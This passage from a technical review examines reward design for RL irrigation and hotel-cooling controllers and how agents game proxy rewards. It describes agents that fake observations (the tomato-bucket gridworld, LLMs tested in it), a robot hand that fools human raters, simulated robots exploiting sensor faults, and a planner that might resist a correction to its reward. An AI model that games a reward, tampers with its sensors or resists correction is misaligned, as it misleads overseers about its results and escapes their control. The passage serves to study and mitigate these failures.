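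Ding's method of choosing the weights could not have exposed this problem. Ding tried many combinations and kept the one that gave the highest rewards in training, so each formula was judged by its own score. This also favours lenient formulas, because lower penalties give a better score for the same behaviour. It would be more informative to compare the trained controllers on measures outside the formula, such as days below the stress line and total water used.

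### Repairing the formula

The simplest fix is to penalize water use at the same rate on both sides of the stress line. The table compares the one-day penalties for tree 1 under four formulas, with the tree again starting 0.10 inch short. The second formula is a simpler reward that Ding tested for comparison, which penalizes water use and shortfall below the line and nothing above it.

| Choice | Published weights | Ding's simpler formula | Water at 3 on both sides | Water at 1 on both sides |
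|---|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just below the line | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Just above the line | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.35 |

With a water penalty of 1 per inch on both sides of the line, the controller gains by watering up to the line and loses a little by going further. With a penalty of 3 on both sides, the step disappears, but a controller that looks only one day ahead does best to apply no water. An inch of irrigation removes 0.288 inch of shortfall, which is worth 2.88 at a shortfall penalty of 10 per inch, so the water penalty must be below 2.88. For tree 2 the limit is 3.25. These limits matter for a controller that looks only one day ahead, or on the last day of a training run. Over a longer period a higher water penalty can work, because today's water also reduces tomorrow's shortfall.

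Ding's simpler formula doesn't penalize reaching the healthy range, so the controller has no reason to stay below it or to avoid overwatering. The full formula imposes a heavy penalty for crossing the stress line, but in the season-long simulation it used only 2.04% less water than the simpler one.

A designer who wants to keep the published prices can instead raise the penalty for dry soil, for example from 10 per inch to 100. Stopping short of the line then scores better than crossing it only if the soil ends within 0.007 inch of the line. The incentive still exists in principle, but ordinary variation in weather and sprinkler output would make such a narrow target hard to hit, and missing it on the dry side would bring a large penalty.

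Neither repair provides a margin for error. The designer can add one by measuring the shortfall from a level above the stress line. The threshold rule in Ding's trial started watering at 4.96 inches, a tenth of the way up the healthy range. If the formula counted anything below that level as a shortfall and penalized water use at the same rate throughout the range, the lowest total penalty would come from keeping the soil 0.24 inch above the stress line. Guarding against the probes' full stated error would take a margin of 0.7 inch.

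### Low water use at a high cost

A controller can save water and still be failing. In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five irrigation methods using field records from potatoes in Michigan and maize in Texas and Colorado. In their own controller, also called Mímir, a large language model proposes each day's irrigation, and conventional software simulates the effect and chooses the final amount. They scored each method by a "control cost", a weighted sum of the water applied, the shortfall in soil moisture below a stress threshold, runoff, and drainage below the roots.

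| Method | Control cost | Irrigation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mímir | 100.94 | 2.58 |
| Refill the soil once half the available water is gone | 134.33 | 10.58 |
| Replace estimated losses | 440.74 | 12.70 |
| Replay the recorded irrigation | 790.51 | 5.32 |
| DRLIC | 924.47 | 0.35 |

DRLIC used by far the least water but had the highest control cost, nearly seven times that of the simple refill rule. Because it would rank first on water use alone, Liu and colleagues advise reading water use only together with control cost. They saw the same pattern when they removed the simulator from Mímir, with irrigation falling from 3.29 to 0.45 mm and control cost rising from 149.5 to 730.5.

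However, the comparison is weak evidence about Ding's own system, because Liu and colleagues reproduced DRLIC themselves and ran it on different crops. They describe the inputs and limits they gave it, but not the reward they used to train it. The result also does not confirm the calculation for tree 1, which predicts that the controller would hold the soil just below the stress line rather than barely irrigate.

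The scores also warrant caution. The comparison was retrospective, with a soil model calculating what each method would have done to the soil, and nobody measured yields. The weights in the control cost are unpublished, so a reader cannot tell how much of DRLIC's 924 comes from dry soil. The irrigation that people actually applied scored almost as badly as DRLIC. This may be partly because the Colorado maize came from trials that deliberately limited irrigation, but without yields it is hard to know whether those crops did poorly or the control cost is a poor proxy for their health. The irrigation figures are also unclear. Liu and colleagues define them as totals, but the maize policies in the 2025 simulation needed 180 to 255 mm a season, so the figures are more likely averages over a shorter period.

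### Why a hotel controller earns nothing for extra savings

Cooling a building involves a similar trade-off between comfort and energy. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe an RL controller that sets the chilled-water valves of a hotel's cooling units every five minutes. Its reward has four parts:

reward = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy − charge for moving the valve − charge for opening the valve

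The comfort term is 0 when the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target and falls to −1 at a difference of 2 °C. The energy term is −1.5 times any energy a unit uses above its target, or −2.5 times for large air-handling units, and is zero when the unit uses less than its target.

Ali and colleagues rejected a bonus for using less energy than the target, which would have matched the penalty for using more, because a closed valve would earn it while comfort collapsed. Suppose the energy target is 0.5 on the formula's scale (an invented figure) and each unit saved earns 1.5. A closed valve uses no energy and earns 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The comfort term can subtract at most 0.4, however hot the room becomes. Leaving aside the two valve charges, the closed valve scores 0.05, which is higher than the score of 0 for a comfortable room that exactly meets the energy target. Without the bonus,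 the closed valve scores −0.4.

Even without the bonus, the score can still favor undercooling. The penalty for opening the valve applies even when energy use is below the target, and its size is unpublished. The target is also low, at the 5th percentile of energy use while the equipment is running, so normal cooling nearly always exceeds it. Each unit of excess lowers the score by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, while discomfort never lowers it by more than 0.4. If keeping a room comfortable takes more than 0.44 units above the target, an uncomfortable room scores better. This figure is also calculated from the printed formula, and the paper does not show how often real cooling exceeds the target by that much.

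The cap on discomfort is also a problem, because a room 6 °C too warm scores no worse than one 2 °C too warm. In one training run in simulation, units spent between 11% and 51% of the time more than 2 °C from their target, where the comfort term gave the controller no signal that cooling would help. A penalty that keeps growing with the error would avoid this. Ali and colleagues dropped the energy term for the small fan-coil units, which cool individual spaces.

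There are no results yet from a hotel that this controller runs. Since September 2026 it has operated in shadow mode on 104 units at one hotel, where software records its commands without carrying them out. The hotel's energy meter is awaiting repair, so Ali and colleagues also cannot yet calculate the energy part of the result.

In irrigation, charging for energy can lead to a different choice from charging for water. Growers with micro-sprinklers mostly water at night because, according to Ding, daytime evaporation can take 14% to 19% of the water. Suppose a controller's objective includes the cost of electricity for pumping but no charge for water, and electricity is 20% cheaper by day than at night. If night watering loses nothing, delivering the same amount to the soil by day takes 16% to 23% more water but costs 1% to 7% less, so the controller would water by day. A grower with a limited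 water supply therefore needs a charge or limit on water as well as on electricity.

### Floors, priorities and constraints

All the formulas so far allow enough savings to make up for some harm. In assessing DRLIC, Ding instead states the aim as using as little water as possible while keeping the soil above the stress line. A designer can write that aim into the controller as a hard floor. The controller rules out every option that would leave the soil below the line and picks the remaining option that uses the least water. For tree 1, that is 0.347 inch, whatever the price of water.

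A hard floor needs a rule for days when no option meets it, for instance because the sprinklers cannot keep up with a heatwave. One such rule is a strict priority ordering, in which the controller chooses the option with the fewest violations and uses cost only to break ties. Mímir's software selects each day's irrigation this way. However, counting violations treats soil that is slightly too dry the same as soil that is far too dry. If a tree's soil will end up below the floor whatever the controller does, every option has one violation, and a tie-breaker based only on water use would give the tree no water. The tie-breaker must therefore also include the size of the shortfall.

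The protection from putting violations first also depends on what counts as a violation, and it is small if the lower limit for soil water is set very low. In an illustrative example from Liu and colleagues, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water, with the wilting point at 10.5 mm and field capacity at 71.8 mm. Only 15% of the available water remains, well below the 50% at which the simple refill rule would irrigate. The language model first proposes 8 mm, then 4 mm, and finally none, after the simulation shows that the soil would stay above the configured lower limit for another day without irrigation. The expected loss of 3.8 mm would leave about 9% of the available water.

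Hard floors and priority orderings solve the exchange-rate problem but not the problem of missing sensors. In the ten-plot field, a controller with a hard floor under its single moisture reading would water only the sensor's plot, since that satisfies the floor with the least water. A priority ordering gives the same result. A one-sided penalty, which applies only to water beyond what ten plots normally need, does slightly better because the healthy field and the dry one score the same, as they would with no penalty.

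Constrained reinforcement learning includes such limits in the training itself. The learner maximizes reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a set limit. Training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of harm. The designer can fix the size of the penalty, as Ding did with the penalty of 10 per inch of shortfall, or let the training algorithm raise it until the harm falls within the limit. The limit usually applies to an average, so the harm can still exceed it on some days. An average shortfall of 0.05 inch a day, for example, allows ten days in a 30-day month at 0.15 inch if the other days have none.

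*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tests a fixed penalty on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same score as disposing of it. After training on the sensor's count alone, the robot covered two squares, put no dirt in the bin, and scored 23 of a possible 24 points.

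A second robot lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Hiding a unit of dirt still earned 1 point from the sensor, so the robot lost 1 point overall by doing it. This robot also reached 23 points, but it covered nothing and put two of the four units in the bin. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of actual cleaning. Both robots worked on a single layout.

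In this small world, every point the robot gains from the sensor comes either from dirt it puts in the bin or from an action that the penalty covers:

points gained = units in the bin + penalised actions

For the second robot this gives 3 = 2 + 1. The study's text describes this robot as free of both forms of gaming, but the 1 in the study's accounts is a unit of dirt that the robot picked up and never delivered. The first robot's figures are slightly inconsistent. It started with 20 clean squares and scored 23, so three squares changed, but the accounts list only two.

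The equation also shows that if the software ended each run after a set limit of penalised actions, the number of units in the bin could never fall short of the points gained by more than that limit. The study derives this guarantee but does not test it. A robot that stood still would also satisfy it, so the designer still has to reward cleaning. The guarantee holds only if the designer has identified every way of gaining points without cleaning, which is much easier on a 25-square grid than in an orchard.

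For the ten-plot field, the equivalent is a limit on how many plots go without water on a dry evening, counted using a flow meter at each valve. If the limit is zero, the controller has to water all ten plots, and the water penalty can only discourage overwatering. This works because the meters cover the nine plots that the moisture sensor misses, though they measure only the water passing each valve, not how much reaches the roots.

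## Keeping the controller from acting on its own sensors

Flow meters, floors and well-chosen penalties all depend on sensor readings that reflect real conditions. Sensor tampering undermines them because the controller changes the reading without producing the condition the reading is supposed to indicate. Suppose a moisture probe sits directly under a dripper. Short, frequent pulses of water could keep the soil there wet while the rest of the root zone dries out. A learning controller could settle on short pulses simply because they score as well as long ones and use less water.

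### A bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered

The simulated garden that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 is the standard test of this behaviour. An agent moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so without rewatering about half would be dry after 23 steps. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on the one square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although standing there waters none of them. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

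Standing in the bucket square earns the maximum reward at every step. An agent that waters the tomatoes can at best match that, and on average it earns less because the plants keep drying out. Leike and colleagues trained two common learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair. They ask how the agent could know that the square only changes its view and isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant. While the agent stands there, a bucket and a sprinkler would produce the same observations and the same reward, even though the designer would welcome the sprinkler and reject the bucket.

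The agent could tell a sprinkler from the bucket by stepping off the square. After a sprinkler, about 97% of the plants would still look watered one step later, whereas after the bucket the dry ones would look dry again. But the agent has no reason to step off, because staying put already earns the maximum reward, and learning the difference wouldn't change the reward for standing in the bucket. The designer does have a reason to run this kind of test. In an orchard, a small wet patch around a probe should lose water quickly to the drier soil around it once irrigation stops, while a properly watered root zone should dry more slowly.

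The problem extends beyond these two algorithms. Leike and colleagues cite a result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that any pure RL agent is vulnerable to a device that alters its observations. One response is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states as well, for example through a person's judgment of a situation the agent is not in. With several sources, the agent can detect and discard a corrupted one, as long as the bucket leaves some of them unaffected.

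### The same garden with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the garden to text and tested four language models released in 2025. The models received no training on the task, and each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Score for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered | Share of the first score due to illusion |
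|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0% |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained nothing from the bucket and had the highest true score, but it reached only a third of the roughly 15 points that Çağatan and Zhao estimate to be possible. That estimate comes from the 2017 paper, where episodes ran for up to 100 steps, so the maximum for these shorter runs may be lower.

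Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observations. However, their prompts gave each model only the grid, the symbol for its own position, the four possible moves and its recent history. The prompts didn't mention a reward or tomatoes that needed water, and a model can't be gaming a reward it doesn't know exists. GPT-5-mini may have mistaken the bucket square for a destination. Qwen3-235B-Thinking made a similar mistake in the study's test of whether an agent avoids being shut down. It looked safe and scored well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked into it.

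To check whether the missing goal explained such results, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a boat-race task. Its true score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the gap, but a gain of 31 points suggests that the missing goal mattered a lot. The check also used a different task and the one model that showed no gap in the garden task.

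Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence that optimising a reward can produce such gaps. They trained smaller models on the visible score in the boat race. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with about 22 visible points and a true score near zero, because they moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Neither model had such a gap before training. They did not run this training in the tomato garden, so the 2017 experiment is still the clearer demonstration that training on a reward can lead an agent to use the bucket.

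### A robot hand between the camera and the object

A person watching through a camera can also be part of the measurement channel. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using people's judgments of its behaviour. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post about training on human feedback, attributes the error to the evaluator's single viewpoint.

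The camera recorded the scene accurately, but people misjudged depth in the flat image. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue. The lines would not reveal other problems, such as a grip too weak to lift anything. A second camera at the side would also have shown the gap between hand and object. Placed next to the first, it would have given almost the same misleading picture.

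### Changing the formula or changing its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent can gain by interfering with its reward. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from the agent's action, through whatever the action affects, to the reward. If one path runs through the sensor, and changing the sensor can raise the reward, then tampering with it is what they call an instrumental goal, a useful step towards a higher reward.

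They distinguish two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering changes the formula, as when an irrigation controller with access to its own settings lowers the moisture target. RF-input tampering ("RF" stands for reward function) changes the information that goes into the formula. The tomato bucket and the wet patch around the probe are examples of the second kind.

The remedy for the first kind is to make the agent judge its plans by the formula it has now. Suppose a controller could rewrite its formula to give 100 points for dry soil. Dry soil scores badly under the present formula, so a plan to make that change and let the soil dry out would score badly too. This works only if the agent can predict the results of a plan and apply the present formula to them. An ordinary trial-and-error learner, which receives a number after each action, would still learn from the altered reward. The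 present formula also has to be right. If a grower later wants to correct a bad target, a planner that judges everything by the old formula may count the correction as a loss and have a reason to prevent it.

Judging plans by the current formula does not stop the second kind of tampering, because a wet reading still scores well under that formula, whatever caused it. The remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's best estimate of the physical state instead of from the raw reading. For irrigation, the estimate could come from a soil-water model that uses the probe as one piece of evidence among several. The model must represent the fact that wetting the probe does not wet the roots, and someone must identify which part of the model stands for the water available to the tree. The model also has to learn from the accuracy of its predictions and not from the reward, or training may favour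 an estimate that overstates the controller's performance.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the two remedies together can remove the agent's incentive for both kinds of tampering. A controller without that incentive may still produce a wet patch by accident, for example because a pipe leaks next to the probe.

### Gaits that trigger a false speed reading

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by present values into a working training method. Two of its tests use simulated robots whose movements trigger a sensor fault.

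The Ant, a four-legged walker, earns reward for moving forward. On a real walking robot, hard footfalls can overload the accelerometer and make the robot appear faster than it is. To imitate this, Opryshko and colleagues added a bonus whenever the Ant's contact force exceeded 400 and its speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units. The bonus was ten times the contact force, or more than 4,000 points per step. In the second test, a running robot called HalfCheetah got a bonus when it ran faster than 6 with its front tip more than 0.23 below the reference height. The bonus was one point for each millimetre below that height, or at least 230 points per step. This imitates an optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from the movement of the ground in its image and reads too high when it is too close to the ground.

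TD3, a standard algorithm for controlling continuous movement, learned to pursue both bonuses. On the Ant's true score, which excludes the bonus, it did worse than TD3 trained without it. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking hard footfalls led to unstable gaits. These experiments show that a standard learner will seek out a movement that triggers a fault if the fault raises its reward. They are weaker evidence about real sensors, because the simulation added the error directly to the reward and did not corrupt the readings that the robot used to move.

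The new method works on top of a standard learner and keeps a memory of experiences for training. It also maintains two predictors, one for the reward of an action and one for the total reward that will follow. When an observed reward differs from its prediction by more than a set amount, the method checks the experience before storing it:

1. It makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
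2. It simulates the behaviour that each copy has learned, from the same starting positions.
3. It scores both behaviours with the current predictors, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

For the Ant, training on the false bonus leads towards hard footfalls. The current predictors were trained on ordinary movement and assign no value to the bonus, so the copy trained on it scores lower and the method discards the experience. On all three robot tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. The third task used an arm with a hidden button worth 50 points. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3 alone.

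Simpler versions performed worse in a small grid world. Discarding every surprising reward also removed useful information, and the agent never reached the best performance. Keeping suspicious experiences but penalising them heavily made detection less reliable, because the temporary copies no longer learned the behaviour the check was meant to expose.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of each check. If every score is within ε of the true long-term reward, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2ε. The method therefore always rejects an experience that would lower true reward by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 5, and the true reward is 100 for the copy without the experience and 88 for the copy with it. The first copy scores at least 95 and the second at most 93, so the method rejects the experience.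 If the second copy's true reward were 92, it could score 97, and the method could accept the experience. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could add up. A designer who can't measure the true reward also usually can't check ε.

The predictors also need experience that is free of tampering. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues had to build versions without the exploit. When they skipped this preparation in one grid world, the method did no better than the ordinary learner.

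Clean early data may account for much of the benefit. Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward predictor on that data, froze it, and used its predictions in place of the observed reward, with no check. The resulting learner matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. This defence needs much less computation, but a frozen predictor is another proxy. In one of ten Ant runs, the learner exploited the predictor's errors, driving the predicted reward far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

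The tomato garden was harder, and the full method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model of the world in which the bucket did not change the plants. That model distinguishes the bucket from the sprinkler only because someone who already knew the difference built it. An irrigation controller would face the same difficulty. If its reward comes directly from the probe, a false wet reading leads the predictor to expect a high reward, and the controller receives one. The two rewards match, so the experience goes into memory unchecked. The method is also little help with the ten-plot field, where the score favours neglecting nine plots from the first day and the predictors would learn to value that neglect.

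### Stopping random faults and stopping a controller that gains from them

Engineers usually design sensor checks for faults that occur independently of what the controller does. A controller that benefits from an error can repeat it every day and keep it within the check's tolerance. Searches up to October 2026 found no published test of redundant probes or water-balance checks against such a controller. The assessments in this table therefore rest on reasoning and the worked examples that follow, except for the limits and the cap on learning, which come from the hotel system.

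| Defence | Against a random fault | Against a controller that gains from the error |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on possible readings | Stops impossible values | Lets through any false value within the limits |
| Cap on what one reading can teach | Limits the damage from a brief spike | Gives way to a steady bias |
| Median of three probes in one spot | Survives one failed probe | Fails, because one wet patch covers all three |
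| Lowest of several probes, far apart | Overwaters if one probe fails dry | Works unless the controller can wet every probe cheaply |
| Daily water balance | Catches a sudden jump | Misses a small error repeated daily |
| Water balance added up over weeks | Catches slow drift | Works if the controller cannot influence the other data |

Suppose each of three probes has a 1% chance of being stuck on "wet" on a given day, independently of the others. Their median is wrong only if at least two are stuck, which happens on about 0.03% of days. The calculation doesn't account for tampering, which can give the errors a common cause. If the probes sit together under one dripper, a short pulse wets all three.

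Spacing the probes out helps, but the rule for combining their readings also matters. Suppose three probes in dry soil each read 20%, and the controller wets the soil around one until it reads 30%. The average rises to 23.3%, while the median and the lowest reading stay at 20%. If the controller can wet the soil around two probes, the median rises to 30% and only the lowest reading still reflects the dry soil. But if a probe fails and reads 0%, a controller that follows the lowest reading will flood the field, whereas the median barely changes. A designer could use the median for daily control and have the field inspected when the lowest reading is far below it.

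Such an alarm can't be very sensitive, because matching probes in the Spanish apple orchard disagreed by up to 5 percentage points even without tampering. An alarm with that much tolerance could miss a false rise larger than the typical daily change in moisture at 15 cm. Comparing each probe with its own history would allow a tighter limit.

Using sensors of different physical kinds protects against faults that affect one technology, such as salt disturbing a capacitance probe, but not necessarily against tampering. A tensiometer, which measures how strongly the soil holds its water, will also read wet if it sits in the same wet patch. An infrared thermometer pointed at the leaves is a better second sensor because its reading depends on the water the tree has taken up. Leaves that are short of water evaporate less and become warmer. But a sprinkler can still distort this reading by wetting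 and cooling the leaves just before the measurement. A set of sensors protects the system's purpose when making them all read well is harder for the controller than watering the trees properly.

A water balance checks the probe against the water that entered and left the soil:

expected soil water = yesterday's soil water + irrigation and rain that soaked in − water lost to the crop, evaporation and drainage

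An almond orchard loses about 0.16 inch of soil water on a dry day, by Ding's figures. A controller could keep the probe's reading constant with tiny pulses of water that hardly reach the roots. The water balance would then predict a fall of 0.16 inch each day, while the probe showed none. An alarm set to sound when the daily gap reaches 0.2 inch, to allow for ordinary errors, would never sound. After ten days the trees would have lost 1.6 inches of soil water, about two-thirds of the healthy range.

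Adding up the daily differences would expose this. If the balance has a typical random error of 0.1 inch a day, the errors partly cancel and typically total about 0.3 inch over ten days, while the tampering adds 1.6 inches, all in one direction. The running total also accumulates steady errors. Overestimating the crop's water use by 0.02 inch a day would add 0.6 inch in a month, so someone has to reset the total from time to time with a soil sample. The irrigation figure should come from a flow meter and the weather from a station that the controller can't affect. If the balance takes its starting point each day from the same probe, the false reading also erases the evidence from the day before.

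The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe has five gates between its sensors and a forecaster that learns from every five-minute reading:

- the first fills in missing readings from the unit's usual daily pattern;
- the second limits values to a plausible range;
- the third replaces invalid numbers with zero;
- the fourth rejects invalid learning steps and caps the size of valid ones;
- the fifth protects the stored model from interrupted or mismatched updates.

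Ali and colleagues argue that a single bad reading can move the forecaster's parameters only by a small, fixed amount, however large the error, and that the next good reading moves them back. After three temperature spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in their data, the forecasts settled within one to nine readings, or at most 45 minutes. They concede that a bad reading inside the plausible range still moves the parameters once.

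A controller that gains from an error would repeat it over many readings. Suppose one reading can shift the forecast by at most 0.01 °C. A sensor that always reads 2 °C too cold could then bring the forecast to the false temperature in 200 readings, or less than 17 hours, because no accurate reading would correct it. The gates also protect only the forecaster. The valve controller's reward uses the measured temperature, so if a vent blew cold air straight at the sensor, the controller could receive the full comfort reward while the room stayed hot.

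One of the hotel system's design principles is to verify results with an instrument the system cannot influence. Ali and colleagues apply it to energy by comparing metered use with an estimate of what the previous control system would have used. If a controller made the room sensors read too low, this check would show a real saving, because keeping a room hotter takes less cooling. To verify comfort, the hotel would also need room thermometers whose readings are not used in the reward or in training.

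## Training in a simulator without learning its errors

A controller can also earn a false score before it reaches a real field or building, by exploiting errors in the simulator where it trained. Designers can rarely do without a simulator, because soil and buildings respond slowly. Ding estimated that training in an orchard would take 384 years. That is an extreme case, but training in a hotel would also take years. Ali and colleagues describe a training run of 600,000 steps, which would take a single cooling unit nearly six years at one decision every five minutes.

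### A straight-line model of the soil

Ding's simulator predicts each tree's soil water with one line of arithmetic. For tree 1, in inches:

next day's soil water = 0.973 × today's soil water + 0.288 × (irrigation + rain) − 0.103 × evapotranspiration + 0.003

Evapotranspiration, here estimated from the weather, is the water that evaporates from the soil or passes through the leaves. Ding chose the four numbers that best matched two months of readings. The formula accounts for 98.2% of the variation in those readings (R² = 0.982).

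Most of that accuracy probably comes from the first term. Soil water changes little from one day to the next, so yesterday's value is already a good forecast. Suppose soil water typically varied by 0.5 inch around its average during the two months, and daily irrigation by 0.2 inch (invented figures). Irrigation, whose effect the controller needs to learn, would then explain only about 1.3% of the variation, and a formula that ignored it could still reach an R² of about 0.97.

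The formula also responds weakly to hot weather. With 5 inches of water in the soil and 0.2 inch of evapotranspiration, it predicts a loss of 0.15 inch a day. Doubling the evapotranspiration, as a heatwave might, raises the loss only to 0.17 inch. That may be roughly right for young trees with few leaves, but two months of readings are little evidence that it holds across the ten years of weather on which the policy trained. If the formula understates the effect of heat, the policy learns to prepare too little for it.

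Commands that nobody tried during those two months are another problem. The simulator's linear formula gives every inch of water the same effect, however the controller delivers it. In the simulator, one inch applied on the first night adds 0.23 inch to tree 1's soil water ten days later, while a tenth of an inch on each of the ten nights adds 0.26 inch. The formula favours light, frequent watering, which Ding, in criticising another team's lawn controller, notes has proved inefficient. The formula cannot represent that inefficiency, whatever its coefficients, so a policy could learn to water this way and score well for it.

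### Hot room, open valve

Ali and colleagues had no physics simulator of their hotels, so they built a simulator from the control system's records. Given a cooling unit's condition and a proposed valve position, it found the seven most similar moments in that unit's log and based its prediction on the changes that followed.

The old control system opened the valve when a room was hot, so open valves appeared in the log alongside hot rooms. On some units the simulator reproduced this association instead of the valve's cooling effect. On most of the units that cool rooms directly, moving the valve did not change the simulated temperature.

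The energy predictions were also wrong. On 26 of 45 units, energy use in the simulator fell as the valve opened, with a correlation of −0.19. In the raw records that the lookup drew on, the two rose together, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97. The lookup lost this relationship because its energy figures depended on the matched moments, not on the proposed command.

A policy can profit from such a simulator in a few steps. The temperatures here are invented:

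1. A room is at 26 °C, two degrees above its target, and the policy tries closing the valve.
2. The log has no hot room with a closed valve, so the simulator matches the situation to evenings when the valve was closing and the room was cooling after sunset.
3. It predicts that the room will cool by 0.1 °C.
4. The comfort score improves and the charge for opening the valve disappears, so training makes closing more likely.
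5. After many repetitions, the policy closes valves in hot rooms. The simulated rooms cool down, but real ones would get hotter.

Where the energy error applies, the same process could instead teach a policy to open valves too far, because doing so appears to save energy.

Ali and colleagues don't report a policy that learned exactly this. In the 600,000-step run, the reward never improved because the simulator did not respond to the policy's commands. For one unit, a policy reduced simulated comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3% while using 90.2% as much energy as the simulated historical control. They label this a result about the simulator, and it is not evidence that the policy would perform the same way in a hotel.

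They patched the simulator with formulas for temperature and energy, fitted separately to each unit. The energy formula required energy use to rise as the valve opened. This corrected the direction of the predicted change and cut the error in six-hour energy forecasts to about a sixth. But each unit needed its own checks, and policies trained from scratch kept moving into situations the log did not cover. Every remedy that worked pulled the policy back towards recorded behaviour, where a simulator is unnecessary, as Ali and colleagues point out. They retired the simulator, which also needed a new training campaign for each site and produced policies that could not adapt to changes in the building.

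### Learning from records instead

The redesigned controller learns from recorded transitions. Each transition contains a unit's condition, the command the valve carried out, the reward, and the unit's condition five minutes later. A program on a small computer in the hotel trains the controller on these records every night.

A record shows what followed one command, but not what another command would have done at that moment. Ali and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the records "the one teacher always correct about causality". If the old system opened valves when crowds arrived, and the records don't include the number of guests, a learner can confuse the valve's effect with the crowd's.

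A learner trained without a simulator still relies on its own estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about untried commands just as a simulator can. In a replay of sixty days of data, the valve positions chosen by a version without the new safeguards drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's.

The main safeguard is an anchor, a penalty for departing from a reference policy:

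penalty = weight × (difference in valve position ÷ 10 percentage points)²

The penalty is a quarter of the weight for a difference of 5 points and four times the weight for a difference of 20. Another safeguard ties estimates of future reward to the rewards that followed recorded commands.

Anchoring the learner to 7E weakens this protection. 7E is the policy now deployed in shadow mode, and it was trained in the retired simulator. The hotel carries out only the old control system's commands, so the records show that system's behaviour, not 7E's. Where the two differ, the anchor can keep the learner from matching the recorded commands and preserve an error that 7E learned in simulation. Anchoring to the old system's commands would avoid this but would also discard anything useful 7E had learned.

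Either anchor limits how much the learner can improve. The team's goal for the first four weeks is a median difference of at most 5 percentage points from 7E. A learner that close to its reference will rarely find a much better strategy, and it cannot learn the effect of commands that the hotel never carries out.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

Designers who keep a simulator can build known physical facts into it. Ordinary records may not supply those facts, as *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) shows. A thermostat runs the heating hardest when a room is losing heat fastest, so the temperature barely changes. A model fitted to such records can estimate that heating has almost no effect.

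Wang tested models on pairs of simulated runs that differed only in the thermostat setting. In Chicago's heating season, a conventional model fitted to ordinary records gave the best temperature forecasts, but its error in predicting the effect of a changed setting was 1.36 °C, compared with 0.75 °C for Wang's method. In Phoenix's cooling season, the conventional model gave the worst forecasts and predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 1% of the time. Wang's claim that the best forecaster got the direction wrong combines results from these two climates.

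Wang's method forecasts the temperature without heating or cooling, then adds a separate term for the equipment's effect:

next effect = a × present effect + g × m × control

Here a is between 0 and 1, so old effects fade, and m is a positive factor that depends on the weather and conditions in the room. The designer fixes the sign of g as positive for heating and negative for cooling, so the model cannot predict that cooling warms a room, even if it is trained on misleading data.

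In Phoenix this constraint reduced the error from 0.33 to 0.25 °C. The direction was right 96% of the time without it and 95% with it, so most of the gain in direction came from separating the two forecasts and from one to three days of deliberate changes to the control. Wang measured the effect by comparing runs with identical weather and occupancy, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real building.

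*Counter-Dyna* (2026) describes a related restriction for buildings. Its model predicts only the variables that a command can change, mainly room temperature, and does not predict the weather or energy prices.

A sign constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size or shape. Ding's soil model has the right sign, since more irrigation always means wetter soil, but it still favours light watering. Designers must also choose facts that hold everywhere. They can safely assume that more water means wetter soil, but not that more water helps the crop, because that is false above field capacity.

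### Training in many simulators

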